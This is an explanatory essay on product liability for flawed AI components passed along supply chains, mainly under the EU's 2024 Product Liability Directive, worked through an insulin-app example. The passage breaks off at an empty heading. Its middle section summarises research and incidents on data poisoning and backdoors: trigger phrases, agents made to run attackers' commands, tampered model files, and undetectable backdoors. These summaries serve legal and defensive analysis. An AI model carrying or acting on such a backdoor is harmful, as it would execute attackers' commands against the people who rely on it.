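# Product liability for defective AI components passed along a supply chain

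## The parties, the parts and the basic rules of liability

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a defective product must compensate someone the product injures. It developed around physical goods, and some of its oldest problems concern parts, since a carmaker often buys its wheels from another company. AI products are similar. A typical one combines training data from one firm, a model from another and an application from a third, and any of these components can introduce a flaw. A component may be tangible or intangible, as long as it forms part of the product or connects with it.

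The central European Union text is Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products (the Directive), which replaces a 1985 directive. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Directive extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, to the manufacturers of defective components and software. American law is more scattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful or injurious acts, is mostly state law, and that judges developed many of its principles case by case.

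### The supply chain

Nobody has a complete list of the firms that help build AI systems. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations. Their search started from 36 model developers, so the map is densest around those firms. It also misses private deals, which a lawyer tracing a faulty part would often most want to see.

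Chip makers and cloud companies stand at the far end of that network, but for a flaw in what a model has learned, the chain starts with the data supplier. This may be a platform that collects data from its own users or, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes, a firm that assembles and labels large datasets. The supplier can check its records against the originals, if it still has them, but it cannot tell what a model will learn from them. One supplier can serve several developers. Cen and colleagues record that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has prepared or labelled data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

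The developer trains a foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data and that other firms adapt and build into their own products. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, using billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer knows which datasets it used and how the model scored in its own tests. Its staff can filter that much material by machine but cannot read every record. The developer knows even less about what happens downstream, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that it is unlikely to predict the risks of every modification other firms might make.

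A model host, which stores the model and makes it available, often sits between the developer and its customers. Examples include Hugging Face, a website where people download models, and Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. A host can remove a model it finds harmful, but may have had no part in training it.

The fine-tuner trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, for example on a collection of radiological images, and passes on the altered model. It knows its own data and test results but often knows little about how the developer made the original. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that many parties do it. Williams and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face alone, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

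An integrator builds another firm's model into its own product. It adds an interface, connections to databases or other software, and perhaps filters that block harmful answers. It can test the whole product in the setting where customers will use it. The deployer then uses the system for or on people, as a bank does when it answers customers with a chatbot. The deployer sees real cases, but it generally sees only the system's outputs and whatever documentation came with the purchase. The user sees only what appears on the screen. Some of the people whom a system affects never use it, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call such a person a recipient, meaning someone who experiences what the AI does without any part in producing it.

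One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, supplies them to other firms and runs its own chatbot. Supply can also pass through an intermediary. On the same map by Cen and colleagues, ByteDance accesses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

### Hosted access and downloaded weights

How much a fine-tuner or integrator can examine a model depends largely on the form in which it receives it. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer sends requests and receives answers. Some developers also allow customers to fine-tune models this way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this arrangement as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise from its own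 field. The customer gets a model adapted to its business but may never hold the weights. It can test the model with thousands of questions, but it will find only the errors that those questions trigger.

A firm that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, alter it and study its internal calculations. Williams and colleagues think such a firm may be better placed than a customer using a hosted model to spot and reduce the risks of its own modifications. But a large model contains billions or even trillions of weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Errors might be easier to recognise in the training data, but developers usually don't release it. A few projects, such as the language model BLOOM, have released data and code along with the weights. Most companies limit what they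 disclose about their datasets, sometimes to protect intellectual property and sometimes, Bengio and colleagues add, in a way that conceals the use of unlicensed material.

The form of access also affects who can repair a fault. The host of a closed model can correct it for everyone who uses it. A developer that has released its weights for download cannot recall them or make other firms install a better version, so firms that built on the old copy keep its flaws until they replace it.

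### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known example from manufacturing is *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916). Donald MacPherson was in a Buick he had bought from a dealer when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. Writing for New York's highest court, Cardozo noted evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defective wood and that Buick had not carried one out. The dispute, as Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* recounts, was over whether a car maker owed a duty of care to anyone other than its immediate buyer. The court held that it did, and Buick was liable for a part made by another company because it had failed to inspect it.

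Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. If a flawed glass bottle bursts in a customer's hand, the bottler pays even if its factory took every sensible precaution. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant in the US must generally prove that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a consumer can.

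Strict liability still requires a defect. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone could tell, was working properly. The shop's owners suffered damage, but nothing suggested that a defect in the car caused it.

### Defects and causation

US courts commonly sort defects into three kinds, following the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential statement of the law by a private body of lawyers. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a legal textbook chapter, reprints the definitions. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was, such as a badly fastened axle on one truck. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided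 a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. A ladder built exactly to the drawing has such a defect if its bare metal feet slip on tiles and rubber ones would have held. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, such as a drain cleaner label that omits the danger of mixing the product with bleach.

The type of defect matters because it determines what the plaintiff must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas case, a builder lost control of a nearly new pickup truck and hit two parked cars. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. If the builder had claimed a design defect, he would have had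 to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

The parties also disputed causation. Both sides agreed that the truck's rear axle assembly had come apart. The builder argued that the axle failed and the crash followed. Ford argued that the crash tore the axle loose, in which case no defect had caused the crash. To settle such disputes, courts ask whether the injury would have happened without the defect and whether the connection between the two was close enough to justify liability. The second requirement typically excludes harm that a defendant could not reasonably have anticipated. The Texas court added that a malfunction alone is generally not enough under its law, and that the claimant must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes.

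### When several firms are liable

More than one firm may be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose a court holds a car maker and its wheel supplier liable for a driver's loss of $100,000. The driver can collect the full sum from the car maker, which can then seek the supplier's share from the supplier, a right called recourse. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the car maker bears the loss instead of the driver.

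Under a Canadian negligence statute quoted by the Law Commission of Ontario, the court decides how far each party was at fault. Every party at fault owes the injured person the full amount, but they share the loss among themselves according to fault unless a contract provides otherwise. Some US states have limited or abolished the rule that each party owes the full amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*, and an injured person there may have to collect from each firm separately.

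### The insulin example

A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply to an AI supply chain. A vendor sells contaminated medical records to an American developer. Contamination is a flaw in data or weights, accidental or planted, that passes to whatever others build from them. The developer trains a foundation model on the records and much other material. The model answers ordinary questions about insulin well, but it misjudges the dose for one rare pattern of blood sugar readings. A small German firm fine-tunes the model and sells an insulin-dosing app built on it. A clinic recommends the app to its patients. One of them has the rare pattern, follows the app's advice and is injured.

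The flaw arose with the vendor, and the harm occurred several firms down the supply chain. The vendor had the records but not the model, while the developer had both. However, the faulty records were a tiny part of the developer's training data, and the error appears only with unusual readings. The German firm, as fine-tuner and integrator, could have tested the app on hundreds of typical patients without encountering such readings. Downloaded weights would have given it more to study than hosted access, but nothing in the weights is labelled as a wrong dose. The clinic and the patient saw only the dose the app displayed.

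Better communication would help only in part. Reed and colleagues observe that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. They also observe that a firm may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact. The developer of a foundation model may be unable to foresee the use that causes damage, because the model has so many possible uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast these models with systems built for one task, whose developers know the final use and often work on it with the customer.

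Buick's wheel was a separate object with a known maker, and an expert could examine its broken spokes after the accident. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can then cleanly divide the result into its original components to determine which firm is responsible for each behaviour. A court would have to reconstruct what each firm changed and how each change relates to the injury, which makes litigation longer and more expensive.

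Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole regulatory burden on any one party in such a chain, because that party would be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. Their paper is about regulation rather than compensation, and Microsoft, which supplies AI models, funds the project behind it. Still, the objection has some force for the German firm, which is small and did not choose the training data. Strict liability allows some of this unfairness between businesses because the injured patient had even less knowledge and control than the firms did.

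## How contaminated data or weights reach a finished product

In the insulin example, the flaw came from medical records the developer bought. A developer can also pick up a flaw in data from the open web, either by accident or because someone planted it. Further down the chain, a firm may download a model file that a stranger has tampered with, or train its own model on another model's answers and reproduce that model's faults.

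### Illegal images in a public dataset

LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit research organisation LAION, is a well-documented case of accidental contamination. It consists of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, and anyone who trains an image generator on it downloads the images from those links. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers discovered in December 2023 that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, some of them from mainstream social media. The researchers identified the images without viewing them, using software that computed a hash of each image, a short fingerprint of the file, and compared it with lists kept by child-protection organisations.

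LAION had filtered the data for such material before publishing it, but some links got through, as LAION (2024) acknowledged. Messages that 404 Media found on the organisation's public chat server show that its leaders knew this could happen.

By then other companies had built on the dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, they included the makers of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The AI company Runway made Stable Diffusion 1.5, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Stability AI paid for the computing power behind both the dataset and the model. Hosts such as Hugging Face then offered the model for download, and users fine-tuned their own versions.

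LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the Stanford report and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Producing a clean version took eight months. British and Canadian child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes, Stanford added more, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links. These included 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, and many of the rest were probably dead. LAION could do this without opening any links because in 2023 it had recorded a hash for every image in the dataset. It had recorded the hashes to detect whether someone had replaced the picture behind a link after the dataset's release.

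The clean dataset did not fix models already trained on the old one. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford researchers wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face only in late August 2024, and called this a planned retirement of unmaintained code. According to IEEE Spectrum, users had downloaded it more than six million times in the preceding month, and hundreds of models derived from it remained on another site, Civitai. Copies have since reappeared on Hugging Face. One, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, includes a file identical to the one Runway withdrew.

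Tracing a particular harm to the dataset is harder. About a thousand confirmed links to abuse material among 5.8 billion may have added little to what the model could generate, and offenders also fine-tuned image generators on their own abuse material. Someone who sued over a generated image would have trouble showing which of these sources contributed to it.

### Planted documents

An outsider can also contaminate training data on purpose, usually to plant a backdoor in the model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

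Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

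Planting 100 documents in the training text did not produce a working backdoor. Planting 250 did in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern held when existing models were fine-tuned. The result depended on the number of planted examples, and a hundred times more clean data hardly changed it.

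Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more dangerous behaviour than gibberish: running an attacker's command. They trained three smaller models on contaminated text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The largest, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A second trigger, a string of characters that ordinary text never contains, worked on only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model.

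This attack needed far more material. The planted text was 0.1% of the total, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents are enough to plant a simple behaviour, but making a harmful action reliable may take many more.

The results suggest why a small batch of wrong insulin records could matter, although neither experiment dealt with honest mistakes. If few other documents cover the same rare pattern of blood sugar readings, a large amount of clean text on other subjects may do little to correct the error.

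### Tampered files on a model hub

A firm that downloads a finished model runs the risk that the uploader hid malware in it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times.

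Two of the five models contained a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The more popular one, with 1,488 downloads, used the name of a modified version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that on 26 November the account behind these files changed a script that came with the model, so that every answer began with a command that would start the hidden program. People who had downloaded the files before then had the program but not the command. The other three models tried to make AI coding agents fetch and run a harmful script.

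*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the models, but a copy of one remained on another platform, Ollama. The number of people harmed is unknown, since a download shows only that somebody fetched the file. The harmful parts were in the material packaged with the weights, not in the weights themselves, so somebody who inspected the file could find them.

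### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an existing model has written, and the new model can copy mistakes in that text. If the existing model gives a wrong insulin dose and that answer is in the training data, the new model may learn it.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, so anyone checking the training data would see only numbers. After a "student" model is trained on this data, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

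Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In tests by Nief and colleagues, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at the most favourable setting, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the standard opening instructions it had seen during training, the figure was about 13%. The effect disappeared when the team retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights.

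Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after full retraining in a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different origins. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, those figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points.

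*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors as well as harmless traits such as a fondness for wolves. A firm's model might therefore inherit a backdoor from its teacher model even if the firm deleted every suspicious line from the teacher's answers.

### What survives fine-tuning

An integrator's own fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor it has inherited, but a weakened backdoor can still do damage. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a contaminated model that researchers fine-tuned to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, while the model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a clean model.

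An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports backdoors in robot-control models that worked in 79.8% of real-world tasks after fine-tuning on clean data, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model, so a buyer who tested the model on delivery might find nothing wrong.

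Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked for a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In 115 experiments, they trained a second backdoor of their own design into a contaminated model. This alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the original trigger still worked, worked less well or set off the new behaviour instead. The team then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, which also removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived.

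These results are encouraging, but the experiments used only one model, with 8 billion weights. When the model held several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. A firm would also have to pay for this treatment even when the model had no visible fault.

### What each firm can detect

Ordinary performance tests seldom reveal a backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest contaminated models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The contaminated models almost never ran the attacker's command on requests without the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

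A developer can filter its data before training, but strict filters discard a lot of good material. LAION's automatic classifier for unsafe content had given nearly all the illegal images a very high score. When LAION later removed high-scoring images whose captions contained suspicious keywords, it lost about 65 million image-caption pairs, roughly 29,000 for every link that had matched the hash lists. Hash lists are much more precise, but they match only images that somebody has already reported. No such list exists for newly planted text. Hu and colleagues wrote their planted text as ordinary prose, and because an attack needs so few documents, a filter would have to catch almost all of them.

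Provenance records show where data came from and what has happened to it since. They make a dataset easier to clean up once somebody has found a problem, although they do not show whether a medical record in it is accurate. Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new index and delete the entries that are no longer listed, but a firm that receives only a trained model has no data to compare.

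Hosts can scan the files that people upload, and the November 2026 search shows that a search can cover an entire hub. Nobody knows how many malicious files that search missed. Some uploads do escape the host's own checks. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious upload that drew no warning from Hugging Face, although the site disabled it and 12 related repositories the same day. Such scanners look for harmful code or instructions in the files, so they would not detect a wrong insulin dose that a model had learned.

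Flaws in the weights themselves are harder to find. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and blocks subliminal traits without making the model worse at its task, but the traits tested were preferences for certain animals. Researchers can measure how often a scanner misses backdoors they planted themselves, but those error rates are a poor guide to how often it would miss a backdoor of unknown design.

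An integrator can also limit the damage without finding the flaw. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. An insulin app could similarly reject any dose above a limit set by the patient's doctor, which would stop a large overdose but not a smaller error.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected in any realistic amount of time. In its example, a client such as a bank hires a contractor to train a model for deciding on loans. The model seems to work well, but anyone with a secret key can get whatever decision they want by slightly altering an application.

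"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers a client that can only send the model inputs and see its answers. The contractor builds in a hidden check for a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of the key can produce. The client cannot find any input on which this model and an honest one would differ without forging a signature. The proof works for any model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

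The second result is more surprising because the client can inspect the weights and the training data. The contractor tampers only with the random numbers that the training method uses. To tell the tampered model from an honest one, the client would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. Mathematicians have linked its difficulty to well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof covers one fairly simple training method, random Fourier features, and the paper gives a similar result for a simple neural network under a different assumption. Neither result covers large language models.

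Recent discoveries have weakened some cryptography but not these assumptions. In December 2026 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Those standards rest largely on lattice problems closely related to the one in the second result. In July 2026 Anthropic had also published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that relied on a different lattice problem. The first result does not depend on any particular signature scheme, so a contractor could replace a broken one.

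A manufacturer might cite the theorem to argue that nobody could have discovered a defect. But the theorem applies to a backdoor that a skilled attacker has hidden deliberately, not to an accidental error in medical records. It also concerns detecting backdoors, not removing them. Huang and colleagues erased many backdoors without using knowledge of their triggers, although those backdoors were not cryptographic.

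### Origin, discovery and cost

To assign liability for a contaminated component, a court needs to know where the flaw arose, who could have found it and what that would have required. The origin is clear for LAION-5B because the dataset was public and every bad link was an entry in it. Any developer that used it could have compared the images with the hash lists before training. The comparison takes little computing, but the developer would have needed help from the child-protection organisations that hold the lists. The malicious files of November 2026 were easier to trace because each was posted under a named account, and scanning the files could expose them before anyone ran the model.

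Planted documents are a much harder case. Only the developer is likely to have the full training data, and it would have to look for a few hundred ordinary-looking pages among hundreds of billions of words. Even if the developer found them, an expert might have to retrain the model without them to prove that they caused the behaviour, which would be extremely expensive for a large foundation model.

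In the insulin example, the vendor could have checked its records against the originals, while the German firm would have had to test many unusual combinations of readings and pay a doctor to check the answers.

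## What the EU Directive covers: software, models, data and harm

Before the insulin patient can claim under EU product liability law, a court has to decide whether the thing that went wrong was a product. The 1985 directive left this uncertain for software. It defined a product as any movable, meaning property other than land and buildings, and added electricity. A program on a disc fitted this definition reasonably well because the disc is a physical object. A program that a customer downloaded, or used through a website without receiving a copy, fitted less clearly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) acknowledges in its introduction that AI and other new developments had caused legal uncertainty, particularly about the meaning of "product".

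### Products, components and related services

Article 4(1) of the new Directive still covers all movables, but it now lists software as a product. It also lists electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as a design file that controls a 3D printer.

Recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems as examples of software. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before a directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding in themselves. Software is treated the same whether it sits on a device or the customer reaches it through the cloud. Anyone who develops or produces software counts as a manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI. A company that offers a chatbot free of charge as part of its business has still put a product on the market,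 but free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially falls outside the Directive.

Under Article 4(4), a component can be a raw material, a "related service" or another tangible or intangible item. Article 4(3) defines a related service as a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives as examples the traffic data that a navigation system receives, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant. It includes only services within the control of the product's manufacturer, which can come from other firms if the manufacturer has agreed to their integration. A manufacturer does not agree merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand.

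These definitions easily cover hosted models. Suppose the German firm's app sends each patient's readings to a model on the developer's computers and displays the dose that comes back. The model is software that the app reaches through a network. It also fits the definition of a related service, since the app could not recommend a dose without it and the German firm chose to connect it. The patient's internet connection is just as necessary, but recital 17 excludes internet access because the manufacturer does not control it. The app could still be defective if it gave dangerous advice whenever the connection dropped.

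### Are weights software?

Whether the Directive covers a model is less clear when the developer supplies only a file of weights, which does nothing until another program loads it and performs the calculations. According to recital 13, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as media files and e-books, or to "the mere source code of software".

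A developer could argue from this that weights are information. Like weights, source code determines how a program will behave, yet source code on its own falls outside the rules. Recital 16 adds that digital files as such are not products. The legislators did not mention weights, though their exception for digital manufacturing files suggests that they knew how to include a type of file when they wanted to. That exception does not cover weights, because it applies only to files for producing physical objects.

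The better argument is probably that weights are software. People write source code for others to read and edit, and e-books only for reading, but weights are made to be run rather than read for information. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". In a conventional dosing program, a programmer writes the rule for calculating a dose in code, while in a model, training stores something equivalent in the weights. If the law did not cover the weights, claimants would have less protection simply because the manufacturer had used AI, although recital 3 lists equal protection for all technologies among the reform's aims.

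The AI Act treats a model as part of an AI system, not a system in itself, so a developer that releases only a model's weights may not be an AI system provider. However, recital 13 of the Directive mentions AI system providers as only one kind of software producer, so the developer could still be another kind.

Whether weights count as software matters less once a manufacturer builds them into a product. A component can be any intangible item, so the weights inside the German firm's app are a component even if they are not software. The classification matters more when a user adds a downloaded model to a product without the manufacturer's agreement, because Recital 36 then supports a claim against the component's maker only if the component is itself a product.

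### Training data

The vendor of the medical records is in a different position, because it sold neither a program nor a model. The Directive lists raw materials as both products and components, and recital 16 gives gas and water as examples. The legislators probably did not have medical records in mind, even though people in the industry often call data the raw material of AI.

A claimant could instead argue that the dataset is an intangible item that became part of the model. The vendor would answer that the model doesn't contain the records, because the developer used them to adjust the weights and shipped only the weights. That answer is not conclusive. A miller could say much the same about the flour in a loaf of bread, but nobody would think that baking ended the miller's responsibility for contaminated flour.

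The stronger objection is that the records are information. The vendor's file opened properly and contained no malware. Its only fault was some wrong doses. If a programmer had copied a wrong dose from a medical textbook into an app, few people would call the textbook a component of the app. A court might see little difference between copying that dose and training a model on a digital copy of the book.

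The wording leaves the claimant one argument, that a dataset might be a component even though it is information. Recital 13 provides that information is not a product, but the definition of a component does not require an item to be a product. The definition even includes services, to which the Directive does not otherwise apply. However, Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so a dataset that is only a component may have no manufacturer for the claimant to sue.

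Data that a product looks up while it is running is much easier to classify. If live traffic data can be a component of a navigation system, then a live table of reference doses that an app checks before each recommendation can presumably be a component of the app. The vendor's wrong records could therefore count as a component if the app looked them up every time, but not if the developer had trained a model on them. This is odd, because the patient would receive the same wrong dose either way. LAION-5B is an even weaker candidate for a component, since it contained only links and captions and a non-profit organisation gave it away.

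A claimant can still sue over the model or the app, since either can be unsafe whatever the legal status of the data behind it. The uncertainty about that status therefore mainly protects the data vendor.

### Wrong advice and the KRONE ruling

Even if the app and the model are both products, the patient was hurt by acting on a number on a screen. In *KRONE* (C-65/20), decided in 2021, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered an injury of this kind under the 1985 directive. A health column in an Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

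The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It regarded the advice as a service and the printed paper as merely the medium for it. Because the advice was not an inherent characteristic of the newspaper as a product, a mistake in it could not make the newspaper defective. A physical defect, such as poisonous ink, presumably could have. The reader could still bring a claim on other grounds, such as fault.

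There are two plausible ways to apply this ruling to AI. On the broad reading, *KRONE* is about advice in any medium. The injury happened because a person read a recommendation and chose to follow it, and the same would be true of a dose shown on a screen. Recital 13 gives this reading some support. It excludes information and gives the e-book as an example, so the legislators seem to have extended the Court's distinction to digital content.

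The narrow reading limits the ruling to media that reproduce what somebody has written, such as a newspaper that prints the same text for every reader. The insulin app calculates a dose from one patient's blood sugar readings, which is what the patient uses it for. On this reading, a wrong dose is a malfunction of the software, just as a wrong weight is a malfunction of a kitchen scale.

Several of the Directive's own examples favour the narrow reading. Recital 17 lists traffic data and health monitoring among the services that affect a product's safety, and both work largely by giving people information. Recital 33 discusses smoke alarms, whose defectiveness depends partly on whether they do their job of preventing damage. A smoke alarm also only gives information, and somebody has to hear it and leave the building. These examples would make little sense if wrong or missing information could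 never make a product defective.

The narrow reading therefore seems stronger for a dosing app. It is stronger still if the app controls an insulin pump directly, because nobody has to read or follow any advice. An app that only displays a doctor's article is close to an e-book, so the Directive probably does not cover the article's content, even if it contains typing errors.

A general-purpose chatbot is the hardest case. Like the dosing app, it composes a new answer for each user, but the answer may resemble a magazine article, and the user may have asked about anything. A court would probably consider what the company offered the chatbot for and how people could be expected to use it. The company would have a better chance of relying on *KRONE* than the seller of an insulin-dosing app would. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to decide when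 a software error justifies compensation.

### Harm that counts

The Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and Article 6 limits that damage to three kinds. The first is death or personal injury. The insulin patient could claim medical expenses, lost income and, if national law allows it, compensation for pain and suffering. Injury includes damage to psychological health, but only if it is medically recognised and certified and affects the person's general state of health. A depressive illness that required treatment might qualify, but being upset by a chatbot's answer would not.

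The second kind is damage to property. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen worktop scorched by an overheated appliance, and notes that the old €500 threshold for such claims is disappearing. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work but covers a laptop used for both work and private purposes.

The Directive also does not cover damage to the defective product itself, even when only one component was defective. Suppose a manufacturer builds an electric bicycle with a charging model from another company. The model overcharges the battery, and the fire destroys the bicycle and the owner's garage. Under the Directive, the owner can recover the cost of the garage but not the bicycle, because the manufacturer had integrated the faulty model into it. The owner would have to rely on other rights for the bicycle, such as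 the legal guarantee from the shop.

The third kind, which is new, is the destruction or corruption of data. The rule is stricter than for other property. If a faulty program wipes the mixed-use laptop, the owner can claim for private photographs, but not for a file also used for work. Compensation includes the cost of recovering the data. Someone who can restore everything from a backup for free has not necessarily suffered a loss that the Directive covers.

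Recital 24 lists three types of harm that do not create liability by themselves: pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination. Pure economic loss is money lost without an injury or damage to property or data. The patient's lost wages are recoverable because they follow from the injury, but a person whose AI agent makes a bad purchase has lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws this contrast in discussing JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that their AI agents cause. The Directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it only loses someone money.

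A single backdoor of the kind Hu and colleagues studied in computer-operating agents could cause three kinds of harm, only one of which the Directive covers. If an attacker's command deleted someone's family photographs, that person would have suffered a kind of damage that the Directive covers. If the command copied the photographs to the attacker, the harm would be an infringement of privacy, and if it emptied a bank account, the loss would be purely financial.

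A loan model that rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin would likewise be outside the Directive, even if an expert could clearly trace the bias to the training data. The Directive leaves other liability rules in place, so the applicants might have claims under discrimination law, and people whose data leaks have rights under data protection law. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation to fill the gaps.

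### Start date and national laws

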